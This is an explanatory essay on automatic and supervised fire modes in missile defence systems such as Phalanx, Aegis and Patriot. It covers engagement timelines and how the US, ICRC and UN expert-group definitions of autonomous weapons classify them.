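# Automatic Engagement in Missile Defence and Loitering Weapons, and How Close It Comes to Full Autonomy

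## How an air defence engagement works and how much time it allows

Air defence systems protect ships, bases, armies and cities by finding and destroying incoming aircraft, missiles, rockets or drones. Since the late twentieth century, many of these systems have had a setting in which the computer finds, selects and fires on a target unless a person steps in. Similar devices on tanks shoot down incoming anti-tank rockets. Some loitering munitions, which are expendable armed drones that wait or search over an area before diving on a target, attack objects that no person individually selected. These weapons are the closest that armed forces have come to handing a machine the decision to use lethal force. In debates about autonomous weapons, people cite the record of these systems both as proof that supervised automatic fire works and as a warning about how weak the supervision can become.

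Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), trace the technique to the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and a radiation laboratory at MIT invented during the Second World War. They write that radars and fire-control computers have improved since then, but the operating principle has stayed the same. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, divide the hardware into four parts: the radars, a command module that processes their data and plots possible points of interception, the launchers, and the interceptors, which may be missiles or shells. An engagement is the whole sequence from detecting a target to firing on it and assessing the result.

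### From echo to track

A warship's search radar sends out radio energy as it turns and picks up the reflections. A single echo gives little more than a direction and a distance, so it could come from a missile, a flock of gulls or the top of a wave. Nobody approves individual detections, but people have already decided where the ship will sail, whether the radar will transmit and which parts of the sky it will search.

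When more echoes appear where a moving object should be, the computer joins them into a track, a running record of one detected object's position, speed, course and, later, assigned identity. The operator then sees the track as a symbol on a screen, which can misrepresent what is in the air. For example, American doctrine permits "formation tracking", in which one track with a number attached stands for two or more aircraft flying together. An operator may query a track that behaves oddly or merge two that duplicate each other, but the computer does most of this work because there is so much of it. The Russian S-400 can reportedly follow more than 300 targets at once, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen.

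Next the computer classifies the object, or works out what kind of thing it is, from little information. Systems generally recognise a threat by its trajectory and velocity. The shipboard gun Phalanx, for example, checks whether the object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship and whether its speed falls between set limits. At this stage a person can add information that the radar cannot provide, such as an intelligence report of a launch or a radio call from a pilot in trouble.

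### Friend, foe or unknown

Once defenders know that a track is an aircraft, they still have to establish whose it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the American armed forces' common doctrine on the subject (a new edition followed in April 2023), treats identification as a process with its own criteria and chain of permission. The process ends with the track labelled friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown.

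Positive identification, one of two ways to identify an object, rests on physical evidence about the object itself, such as a visual sighting, its point of origin, its electronic emissions or a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF). In IFF, the ship transmits a radio challenge, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies with the right code. A correct reply confirms a friend. Without one, the aircraft may be an enemy, a friend whose transponder has failed or whose pilot has switched it off or entered the wrong code, or a neutral that carries no military transponder. Boulanin and Verbruggen note this limit and add that IFF is uncommon on close-in weapons, the short-range guns and missiles that form the last defence of a ship or base.

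Procedural identification classifies aircraft by their behaviour. An aircraft that keeps to its assigned route, height and time counts as friendly, while one that breaks the rules may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. Crews also enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft, which the system uses to build zones where it can fire safely. Procedural identification can mistake a lost airliner for an attacker, because both can break the rules in the same way.

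Either an operator or the computer may assign the label. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list Patriot missile batteries and ships with the Aegis combat system among those that have an automatic identification function. This function reduces the workload and saves time in a crowded sky, but it can also lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, and mistaken protection of enemy aircraft. Another shortcut extends the identity of one aircraft to others flying in support of it, which the Joint Chiefs describe as "guilt by association".

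Commanders sometimes accept these risks on purpose. The doctrine gives the example of many enemy aircraft and cruise missiles attacking at once, possibly with weapons of mass destruction. A commander may then accept weaker identification, and a greater chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft, to keep any attacker from getting through. This is a human decision about killing, but it covers a whole phase of a battle, and the commander may never see the track to which it later applies.

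### Ranking, weapons and permission to fire

If several hostile tracks appear together, the computer ranks them by preset parameters. A close-in weapon generally engages the most imminent threat first. A system that covers a wider area may estimate where each rocket will land to determine whether to intercept it. The computer then assigns each target to a launcher whose interceptor can reach it in time. An operator may change the order, or hold fire to save interceptors for a larger attack.

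The rules of engagement are the orders that set out when, and at what, a force may fire. In American practice, the first version normally comes from a higher headquarters or an existing plan, and commanders and their military lawyers revise it as the campaign changes. A force keeps its right of self-defence throughout. A crew learns how permissive the current instructions are from its unit's weapons control status (free, tight or hold).

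The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the authority to apply the rules into three parts. Identification authority is the power to label a track. Commit authority is the power to order a unit to get ready, for example by sending a fighter towards the target or telling a battery to follow it. Engagement authority is the power to permit the shot. Even where one unit holds both commit and engagement authority, the decision to engage is separate from the decision to commit. A senior commander may delegate commit authority to local air defence commanders but keep engagement authority, so that a junior headquarters does not escalate a conflict by accident.

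The need for speed, however, favours delegation. Under decentralised control, which the doctrine describes as the normal mode, a higher headquarters monitors its fire units and assigns targets itself only when it needs to distribute fire properly or save a friendly aircraft. It supervises by exception because events move too fast for a commander to direct every unit in detail. An operator supervises a weapon by exception for much the same reason.

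### Two modes, and three places for the person

Either a person or the software can give the final authorisation. In semi-automatic mode, which some writers call manual, the system prepares the shot but cannot fire until a person authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires on tracks that meet preset criteria unless an operator uses a veto, the power to halt an engagement that has begun or is about to begin.

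Rules of engagement must also be more specific in automatic mode. A human operator can work with an order that leaves room for judgement, but before a system can fire automatically, someone must translate that order into speeds, headings, zones and identity labels. The possibility that a pilot may be lost, for example, affects the engagement only if the operator thinks of it in time and uses the veto.

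Writers on autonomous weapons describe a person's role as in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must approve each engagement, while a person on the loop watches and can stop it. When the person is out of the loop, nobody approves the engagement or can stop it. Semi-automatic mode keeps the operator in the loop, and supervised automatic mode puts the operator on it. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) points out that these terms describe the relationship between people and equipment, not how intelligent the equipment is. The same launcher can be switched between the two modes.

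Usage is not uniform. Bode and Watts adapt a five-step scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. People deliberate about a specific target before starting an attack.
2. People choose from a list of targets that the program suggests.
3. The program selects the target and needs a person's approval.
4. The program selects the target and gives a person limited time to veto the attack.
5. The program selects the target and attacks with no human involvement.

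They class approval of a target that the program selected as "on the loop", whereas the SIPRI survey classes any engagement that needs an operator's approval as "in the loop". They reason that when the system is running at machine speed, approval can become something like a time-limited veto. This is a fair warning about how much an approval is worth, but the modes still differ. If a distracted or undecided operator does nothing, the weapon fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

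After authorisation the launcher fires, and on many systems a fire-control radar directs the interception. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the supervising operator can always abort the attack. Scharre and Horowitz argue, more carefully and more convincingly, that the time may be too short to prevent a wrong engagement, though the supervisor can still stop the system from carrying on to the next. For example, nobody can recall a gun's shells once they are fired. In the last step, the computer assesses the result by checking whether the track has disappeared or changed course, and then fires again or moves to another target. A person may make the same judgement, usually from the same radar picture.

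### The time a sea-skimming missile leaves

All of this has to fit into the time between first sight and impact, and for a missile that flies just above the waves the curve of the Earth sets the limit. Radar waves travel almost in straight lines, so the missile stays hidden below the horizon until it is close. From a height *h* the distance to the horizon is about √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for that by using a radius a third larger than the real one, about 8,500 km. With the height in metres and the answer in kilometres, the expression becomes 4.12 × √*h*. The radar and the missile each have a horizon, and the radar can first see the missile when the two distances meet:

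distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

For a radar 20 m above the sea and a missile at 5 m, this gives a radar horizon of 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in roughly 92 seconds, and one flying at 900 m/s covers it in about 31 seconds.

Comparing a fast engagement with a slower one shows how much of that time a person can use. The fast one takes six seconds from detection to launch, the figure Boulanin and Verbruggen give for the British Rapier, a land-based missile system. In the slower one, the crew takes 20 seconds to look at the track, discuss it and approve the shot. The interceptor also flies at 900 m/s in this example, an assumption that keeps the sums simple.

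| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to ship | 92 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Interception if the ship fires after 6 seconds | 19 km away | 11 km away |
| Interception if the ship fires after 20 seconds | 16 km away | 5 km away |
| Time for the missile's last 2 km | 7 seconds | 2 seconds |

Against the slower missile, the crew's extra 14 seconds bring the interception about 3 km closer to the ship but still leave time to fire again after a miss. Against the faster one, they don't. A ship that fires after six seconds and misses can go through another six-second cycle and intercept the missile just under 3 km away, but a ship that waits 20 seconds and misses has about five seconds left, too few for another cycle. NATO's air doctrine of February 2026, *AJP-3.3*, describes active air and missile defence as usually layered to allow several engagement opportunities,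 but at this speed a few seconds of deliberation can use up one of them.

These are best-case figures. They assume that the radar detects the missile at the horizon, though waves may mask it and the computer needs more than one echo to form a track. They also assume a single missile. If eight arrived together and one operator had to approve the shots in turn, the operator would have under 12 seconds for each at the lower speed and under four at the higher. A higher radar gives more warning. At 40 m, it would detect the same missile at 35 km. An aircraft at 3,000 m would detect it at about 235 km, which would give a ship receiving the aircraft's radar picture some 13 minutes before a 300 m/s missile could arrive.

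Scharre and Horowitz say supervised automatic modes are needed because reaction times are so short that people could not physically approve each engagement and still defend effectively. The arithmetic supports this for the last 2 km and for large salvos, and very nearly supports it for a single missile at 900 m/s. It does not support it for a lone subsonic missile that the radar detects at the horizon, since an alert crew has over a minute. The need for automatic fire depends on the attack, and a commander may have to choose the mode before knowing which attack is coming.

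Ballistic missiles, by contrast, follow a high arc once their engines stop, so they rise above the horizon early. Detection and warning normally come from sensors outside the theatre, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019), and most ballistic missiles follow more predictable paths than aircraft or cruise missiles. A battery's crew may therefore know that a missile is coming, and roughly where from, well before they can shoot at it. But the warhead comes down very fast and a given battery has only a short time to hit it, so most of the opportunity for human judgement comes before the missile is within range. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call preplanned responses especially important here because of the compressed timelines.

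A small, slow drone usually leaves enough time to react. Even if the radar detects it quite late, it may take minutes to arrive, long enough for a person to approve the shot. Detecting and identifying it is harder, because it returns a weak echo and can look like a bird, and a system designed to detect fast missiles may filter out anything below a minimum speed. Bode and Watts cite media reports that Russian-made Pantsir-S1 systems in Libya struggled to intercept such drones and that drones destroyed some of the systems. If thirty drones arrived at once, the operator might not have time to approve each shot, as with a missile salvo.

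### How many states have such systems

Boulanin and Verbruggen found at least 89 countries with automatic air defence systems in 2017, and 63 of those countries deployed more than one type. Far fewer countries make them. The United States had produced the most, with 11 different systems, followed by Russia with eight. The map accompanying the total covers "automatic" and "semi-automatic" systems together, so the total shows how widely the technology has spread but does not establish that 89 armed forces own a weapon that can fire without approval.

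Scharre and Horowitz's 2015 count for the Center for a New American Security addresses that question more directly. They listed at least 30 countries with defences that have a human-supervised automatic mode, including protection systems for vehicles. They write in one place that these countries use such systems, but in another that they "employ or have in development" at least one, so some may not yet have had a working system. Bode and Watts still relied on SIPRI's count of 89 in 2021. They also cite an estimate of 2,000 close-in weapons on the ships of more than 45 states, and they find that at least 60 states have operated the 28 air defence systems in their own catalogue. The totals differ mainly because each covers a different set of weapons. Because they all count equipment, they don't show how often crews switch on the automatic mode.

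## What semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous mean

Counts of autonomous weapons differ partly because the people counting define them differently. American policy counts a gun that shoots down missiles by itself while a sailor watches as an autonomous weapon, yet campaigners have cited some existing weapons only as "precursors" of the ones they want to ban. The definition matters because a treaty or policy binds only the weapons that fit it.

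### Three separate scales

Scharre and Horowitz trace much of the confusion to the word "autonomy", which people use for at least three things. One is the relationship between person and machine. In this sense, they call a machine semi-autonomous if the person is in the loop, human-supervised autonomous if the person is on the loop, and fully autonomous if the person is out of the loop.

"Autonomy" can also refer to the complexity of the machine. People tend to call a device "automatic" if it responds in a simple, mechanical way, like a toaster, a tripwire or a mine. "Automated" usually describes a more complex system that follows rules, such as a programmable thermostat. Some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn or direct themselves, so that nobody can predict their behaviour just by inspecting the code.

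The remaining scale is the task the machine performs. A self-driving car can drive itself to an address its passenger chose, so it is autonomous in driving but not in choosing the destination. In a weapon, the tasks include finding, following and identifying objects, deciding which to attack, timing the shot, steering the missile and setting off the warhead. A missile that steers itself performs a different task from a battery that selects targets, even if the missile has the more advanced computer.

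A weapon can rank high on one scale and low on another. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a mine and a toaster both run without a person and both work by a simple switch, but their risks are very different because they perform different tasks. An image-recognition program that marks possible tanks for an analyst is far more complex than a mine, but it cannot hurt anyone until somebody acts on its output.

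Arguments about air defence often confuse how autonomous a weapon is with how complex its software is. A shipboard gun from the 1980s can be autonomous even though its rules are simple, because simple rules are enough to pick a target and fire. It is just as wrong to treat that gun's decades of service as good evidence about a weapon that learned to recognise its targets from examples, even if a sailor supervises both in the same way.

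### Why "automatic" and "autonomous" look alike

Scharre and Horowitz find no clear boundary between automatic, automated and autonomous machines. Watching the machines does not help to classify them. Suppose two ships carry identical guns. One ship's computer applies a few fixed rules about course and speed, as Phalanx does, while the other's uses a neural network that learned its responses from recorded radar tracks. If both guns fire at the same 50 missiles and ignore the same 50 airliners in a trial, an observer on the shore has no grounds for calling one automatic and the other autonomous.

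The difference might appear when the guns encounter something the trial left out, such as a damaged helicopter coming in fast. Even then, a badly chosen speed limit could cause an unexpected shot as easily as odd behaviour by the network. More trials help only a little. If a track had six measured properties and each could take 20 values, there would be 64 million combinations, and 100 test targets would cover almost none of them.

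Whether a machine is predictable also depends partly on what the observer knows about it. An engineer who wrote its rules may foresee a shot that surprises the crew, who have never seen the code.

The human role is also hard to see from outside. A Patriot missile launches the same way whether an operator authorised the shot or simply did not stop it. To find out which happened, an investigator needs the mode setting, the computer's log and the crew's account. The main official definitions therefore depend on which tasks the machine can perform without a person, not on how complex it is.

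### The American definitions

The best-known official wording is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The definitions here are those of the January 2023 edition. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, so newer wording may replace them. The directive has three categories:

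- An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system whose design lets operators step in and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the system fails.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

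Supervised weapons are therefore a kind of autonomous weapon, not a category between autonomous and semi-autonomous. "Engage" here means to attack, which is only one step in the sequence from detection to assessment.

The distinction depends mostly on what "select" means. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank them, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. The 2012 edition explained target selection as the determination that a target is to be engaged. On that reading, a Patriot operator who approves a track the computer proposed has selected it, even if the operator did nothing except agree.

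The word "further" implies that someone has already activated the weapon. Activating a weapon does not make it semi-autonomous, however carefully a commander considered the decision. The 2012 edition of the directive used the term "human operator", but the 2023 edition dropped "human". Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human still makes the decision reserved to the operator.

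The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do, but semi-autonomous weapons by what their makers and users intend them to do. For example, a crew may intend a missile that locks on only after launch to hit one aircraft, but its seeker (the sensor in the nose) may find another. The missile is still semi-autonomous under the directive if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view. A crew that fired the same missile into a crowded sky, hoping it would find a target, would be using it much more like an autonomous weapon.

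In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz proposed wording that avoids some of the trouble with "select". Their test is whether a human has decided that those specific targets are to be engaged. Their general approach is close to the directive's because Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 edition, as the introduction to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) mentions.

### The Red Cross and the UN expert group

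The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has since 2021 described autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". It explains that a person activates or launches the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general description, or target profile. The user does not choose the particular target, and may not know exactly when or where the strike will come.

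Earlier ICRC papers used "select" broadly to include searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. In the narrower American usage, a weapon can do all of these and still leave selection to the operator. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch focus on what triggers an attack. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), they define these weapons as selecting and engaging targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". Neither definition depends on whether a person can call off the attack.

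The newest text comes from a group of government experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In 2025 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed covering systems that can "select and engage a target" without intervention by a human user. Delegations then argued at length over whether to add "identify", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The group's working draft from that December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has "identify, select, and engage". Sari quotes the chair's wording as saying that the system does this "without intervention by a human operating the system".

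Adding "identify" to "select and engage" can narrow the class of weapons a definition covers. In some batteries, the crew might label each track as friendly or hostile, and the computer would then choose among the hostile tracks and fire. If a weapon had to do all three to qualify, a government could argue that such a battery falls outside the definition because a person identifies the targets. The chair added a subparagraph to address the worry that "identify" would narrow the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

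The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Before the adoption, he read out how the group understood paragraph 25, which contains the definition. According to a United Nations machine transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them. Whether a system meets the definition does not depend on its design purpose or primary function, and the group had considered proposals to include such criteria but did not adopt them. A government therefore cannot exclude a gun from the definition by calling it defensive.

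He also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they identified. Giving the system a category within which it picks its own targets does not take it outside the definition. For example, six tanks that an officer picks out on a ridge are a specific group, but an order to look for tanks leaves the weapon to select the targets.

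The agreement is looser than the word "definition" suggests. The chair called paragraph 25 a working characterization, and Turkey put on record that it regards the text as descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the July draft of the paragraph as "a workable and principled definition", but delegations were still negotiating the wording in the final week. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* had reported that international forums had no agreed definition, and the September text only partly fills that gap. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument.

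### Seven cases under three definitions

The table applies each definition to the same cases. These results follow from the wording and are not official rulings.

| Case | Person's place | US directive (2023) | ICRC | UN expert group (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside |
| Sea mine | Out of the loop | Exempt | Autonomous | Inside if it can identify ships; doubtful if it reacts only to contact |
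| Close-in gun in automatic mode | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous | Inside |
| Patriot in semi-automatic mode | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Inside on a literal reading |
| Patriot in automatic mode | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous | Inside |
| Loitering munition that searches for radars by itself | Out of the loop if nobody can recall it | Autonomous | Autonomous | Inside |
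| Drone that locks on to a target a person picked | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside, unless it can also find its own targets |

The definitions agree on most of the list. For the homing missile and the drone, a person chooses the specific target and the machine only has to reach it. For the anti-radar munition, a person chooses a type of target and an area to search, and the weapon finds a radar to attack.

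The definitions treat mines differently. The Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive, although they fit the directive's description of an autonomous weapon quite well, because once someone activates a mine, it attacks a ship that nobody picked. Under the UN text, whether a mine counts as autonomous may depend on its fuse. An influence mine compares a passing ship's sound, magnetism or pressure with stored values, which is arguably a crude form of identification. A contact mine responds to a bump, so it is hard to say that it identifies anything. The ICRC's description covers both types, since the ship's arrival triggers the strike. Much of the reluctance to call a mine autonomous probably comes from its simplicity, which is a separate matter from its autonomy.

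Under the American and ICRC definitions, Patriot is not an autonomous weapon while it stays in semi-automatic mode. But the battery also has an automatic mode, and the chair reads the UN definition as depending on what a system is capable of doing. Taken literally, that reading puts Patriot inside the definition even on a day when a person approves every shot. A government might reply that a battery with its automatic mode locked off is not capable of firing by itself, and the chair's statement does not settle the point. The advantage of defining weapons by capability is that inspectors can examine a capability more easily than they can find out how a switch was set during a battle. The disadvantage is that the definition no longer separates a shot that someone approved from one that nobody did, so any rule about approval has to make that distinction separately.

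Scharre and Horowitz argued in 2015 that a definition covering wide swathes of existing weapons is "almost certainly wrong", because people's concerns were about future weapons. This is not a very persuasive reason to leave out weapons that already select their targets. People can accept a broad definition without supporting a broad ban, and the Department of Defense calls supervised guns autonomous but puts them in a separate category.

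### A stop button that nobody has time to press

The supervised category depends on an operator's ability to step in, which a stop button alone does not guarantee. Suppose a missile battery fires two seconds after a track meets its criteria, but the operator needs four seconds to notice the track, understand it and press the button. The operator cannot stop the first shot, even with a working button and perfect attention.

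Under the directive, the battery is autonomous with or without the button. Whether it is also operator-supervised depends on the damage done before the operator can act. If the first missile hits an airliner, "unacceptable levels of damage" have already occurred and the supervised label does not fit. If only a cheap unmanned target drone is at risk, the label might fit, because the operator can still prevent the next shot. The battery's classification under the ICRC and UN definitions is the same in every case, since neither definition depends on a veto. On Scharre and Horowitz's scale, the operator is out of the loop for the first shot, which comes too soon to stop, and on the loop for any later shot the operator has time to stop.

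How much the operator can prevent therefore depends heavily on the spacing of the targets. If ten false tracks appeared three seconds apart, the operator would be too late to stop the battery from firing at the first but could stop it from firing at the other nine. If all ten appeared together and the battery fired at all of them after two seconds, the operator could not stop any of the shots. The spacing varies just as much in real attacks while the weapon stays in the same mode, so "supervised" describes a particular engagement better than it describes a weapon.

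The crew can leave the automatic mode off until it is needed. Deciding when to activate the weapon is often important, but it does not give the crew control over each shot. Sailors who lay a minefield similarly do not control each explosion in it.

If the button meant "fire" instead of "stop", the battery would do nothing until the operator pressed it. With the same two-second limit, the operator could approve in time only by pressing before understanding the track. The American and ICRC definitions would not class this battery as autonomous, because a person has to act before it fires. They depend on who must act, not on how well that person understands the decision. Advocates of meaningful human control want to close this gap with a standard that covers the operator's understanding, time and power, though that standard is disputed.

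### Tan's case for an update

Noah Tan (2026) argued in July, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, that the American definitions need only an update. The Pentagon was pushing to integrate AI into its weapons at the time, and Tan considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

The cases above give his modest position some support. Everything in the table fits one of the three American categories except the mine, which the department chose to leave out. The weak points are in the wording, and the department could fix them without adding categories. It could explain how much an operator must know before approval counts as selection, reconcile "can" with "intended", and say how much time an operator must have for a weapon to count as supervised.

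The best reply is that better wording will not help if the department applies it to the wrong object. CSIS argues that the department should treat the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, and change the definition to match. Suppose one program finds tanks in satellite images, a second decides which to attack, and a third sends the coordinates to a missile, which flies to the coordinates it receives. Someone who examined only the missile would find no autonomy in target selection, because the second program selected the target. The change would make little difference for a Patriot battery, since its radar, computer and launchers already work as one system. It would matter a great deal for forces that connect many sensors and weapons through shared software.

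Even so, this may be a smaller change than it sounds. Scharre and Horowitz already used "weapon system" to include the sensor, the targeting process and the communications links, even when these are on different platforms. An update could make that explicit. It would also have to specify where in the chain the person must be, because a long chain nearly always includes a human. Otherwise, a government could point to the officer who approved the whole operation and call the chain semi-autonomous, even if software had chosen every target.

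## Automatic engagement in Phalanx, Aegis, Iron Dome and tank protection

An officer who switches a weapon to automatic approves in advance every shot that fits its settings, without seeing any of the targets. The scope of this approval varies a great deal. On a tank, it covers rockets about to hit the tank, while on a warship with the Aegis combat system, it can cover any target described in the crew's own written rules.

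### Phalanx and its land version

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that the US Navy first deployed on a ship in 1980. It has an automatic and a manual mode for air targets, according to a Navy training text, *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) describes the automatic sequence. The search radar detects an approaching object at about 10 miles (16 km), and the software starts a track and gives it a priority. At about 5 miles, a second radar locks on to direct the gun. The gun opens fire at about 2 miles, or at a range the software calculates to be better, and continues until it has destroyed or diverted the target. It then turns to the next threat or stops.

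A missile flying at 300 m/s is 54 seconds from the ship at the first of those distances, 27 seconds at the second and 11 seconds when the gun opens fire. At 900 m/s, the times are 18, 9 and under 4 seconds, and at either speed the crew does not have to do anything during that time.

Someone has to choose a threshold for each of the software's three tests, which cover approach, path and speed. The computer can calculate how close an object's present course would bring it to the ship, but not whether it will hit. An object at distance *d*, on a course at an angle *θ* to the direct line to the ship, will pass at a distance of *d* × sin *θ*. An aircraft 8 km away and 2 degrees off the line would pass about 280 m from the ship. An error of one degree in measuring its course would change this by 140 m, roughly the length of a frigate. If the distance threshold is too strict, the gun may not fire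 at a missile that is about to turn towards the ship. If it is too loose, an aircraft whose pilot only intends to pass close by will qualify as a target. The crew can adjust the speed limits by hand, as Boulanin and Verbruggen note. However, none of the three tests establishes whose aircraft it is.

Once the gun is firing, its radar follows both the target and the stream of shells, and the computer moves the barrels to close the gap between them. A person could not make these corrections fast enough. The gun can fire 75 shells a second. If they take a second and a half to reach the target, more than 110 are in the air before the first one arrives, and an operator who stops the gun at that moment cannot stop the shells already fired.

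People have a larger role against slower targets. The Block 1B version entered service in 1999, and operators had to point its early guns at small boats using optical sensors. Block 1B also has control stations where operators can visually identify a target before firing. According to Watts and Bode, Raytheon, the manufacturer, intends these stations for use against helicopters and fast boats at sea, and for confirming incoming threats on land.

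The land version, called Centurion or C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), went to Iraq as early as 2005, where it protected places such as Baghdad's Green Zone. It fires only at incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute this shorter target list to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong thing or harming people nearby. Incoming projectiles carry no people, so the main danger is to whatever lies beyond or beneath the target. C-RAM therefore uses shells that destroy themselves if they miss, and its crew needs to know where friendly aircraft are flying.

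How often crews use the automatic mode is much less clear than how it works. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that close-in weapons normally run in automatic mode with a person watching, because these weapons are the last line of defence. That inference is reasonable, but it isn't a record of what crews do. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary committee in April 2023, cautions that open sources are generally not enough to verify the operator's part in authorising a strike. He suggests a US presentation on C-RAM to the UN expert group as a possible model for disclosure. Advertising is a poor substitute for such disclosure. When Thales says its Goalkeeper gun performs the whole process automatically, from surveillance to destruction, it is describing what the gun can do, not what a navy permits.

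The best-known combat use of Phalanx came decades after its introduction, on 30 January 2024, when the destroyer USS Gravely used it to shoot down a cruise missile that the Houthi movement had fired from Yemen towards the Red Sea. US officials told CNN that the missile came within about a mile of the ship, which at 300 m/s is a little over five seconds from impact. The incident is good evidence that a ship may need a gun that reacts this fast, but weaker evidence about whether the machine selected the target, because neither the use of Phalanx nor the missile's distance shows which mode the crew had chosen.

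### Three accidents with guns

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired Silkworm missiles at the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal-coated strips that confuses a missile's radar. The frigate USS Jarrett was nearby with its Phalanx in automatic mode. The US Department of Defense's report on depleted uranium in the war states that the gun locked onto the chaff and fired a burst. According to the report, four rounds hit the Missouri, but no one was injured.

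Watts and Bode call this a malfunction, with some reason, because a speed test should reject a cloud of chaff, which soon slows down and drifts with the wind. But the crews' actions, launching a decoy on one ship and switching on a gun on the other, were also each sensible in isolation. Together they put a friendly ship behind something the gun's computer treated as a target. An operator on the Jarrett could have checked where the gun was pointing, but might not have had time to stop the first burst.

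In the 1996 accident, an American A-6E Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during an exercise in the Pacific when the ship's Phalanx locked on to the aircraft instead of the target and shot it down. Both crew members survived. Watts and Bode quote an account of the review board's findings that the gun was in manual control and that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before the A-6 had left the gun's range. If the board was right, a person approved firing too early, although people sometimes cite the accident as an example of a weapon running out of control.

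In October 2007, a 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 14 others during an exercise at Lohatlha, when it swung round and fired along a line of other guns. Early press reports, including one in Wired, raised the possibility of a software fault. The official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, but the cause remains in dispute. If the failure was mechanical, the accident has little to do with automatic target selection, because the gun had not selected a target. It would still be relevant to supervision, because the burst was over before anyone could have reacted.

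Three accidents cannot show whether automatic or manual fire is safer. That comparison would require knowing how many hours crews spent in each mode and how many friendly aircraft passed within range.

### Aegis and the rules its crew writes

Aegis, which the US Navy first deployed in 1983, connects a warship's radars, computers, displays and missile launchers. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an article for the Navy centre that develops and tests Aegis, describes a sequence in which the computers merge data from several sensors into one track, human operators select a weapon, and the weapon control system calculates the timing and point of interception. An undated Navy training text, *Fire Control Systems*, calls Aegis the Navy's first system capable of a "fully automatic reaction to intense air warfare". The two descriptions are compatible because a crew can decide how much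 of the process to automate.

Crews do this mainly with doctrine statements, which "define automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions", according to the training text. Each statement is an if-then rule whose conditions can include the track's range, bearing, height, course and speed, how close it will pass, its identity and whether it has answered an IFF challenge. An invented example is: if an object is in the air, within 30 km, below 100 m and approaching faster than 250 m/s, and has not identified itself as a friend, engage it. Crews write general statements and others for the threats they expect in a particular region, and they should revise them when the ship moves.

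Aegis has four settings for engagements:

- In Manual, a person directs each engagement.
- In Semi-Auto, the computer works out how to hit the track, and a person decides whether to fire.
- In Auto SM, the computer does more of the preparation, but despite the name a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship.
- In Auto-Special, the ship fires at any track that fits the active statements unless someone stops it.

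A separate keyed control, the Fire Inhibit Switch, blocks missile launches regardless of what the doctrine statements contain. Boulanin and Verbruggen, drawing on a 2005 simulation study, write that full automatic mode is reserved for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. The most automatic setting of Aegis therefore serves a similar purpose to Phalanx, although Aegis has a much longer range. In peacetime, the US Navy normally keeps a person in the loop and treats the decision to fire as the captain's.

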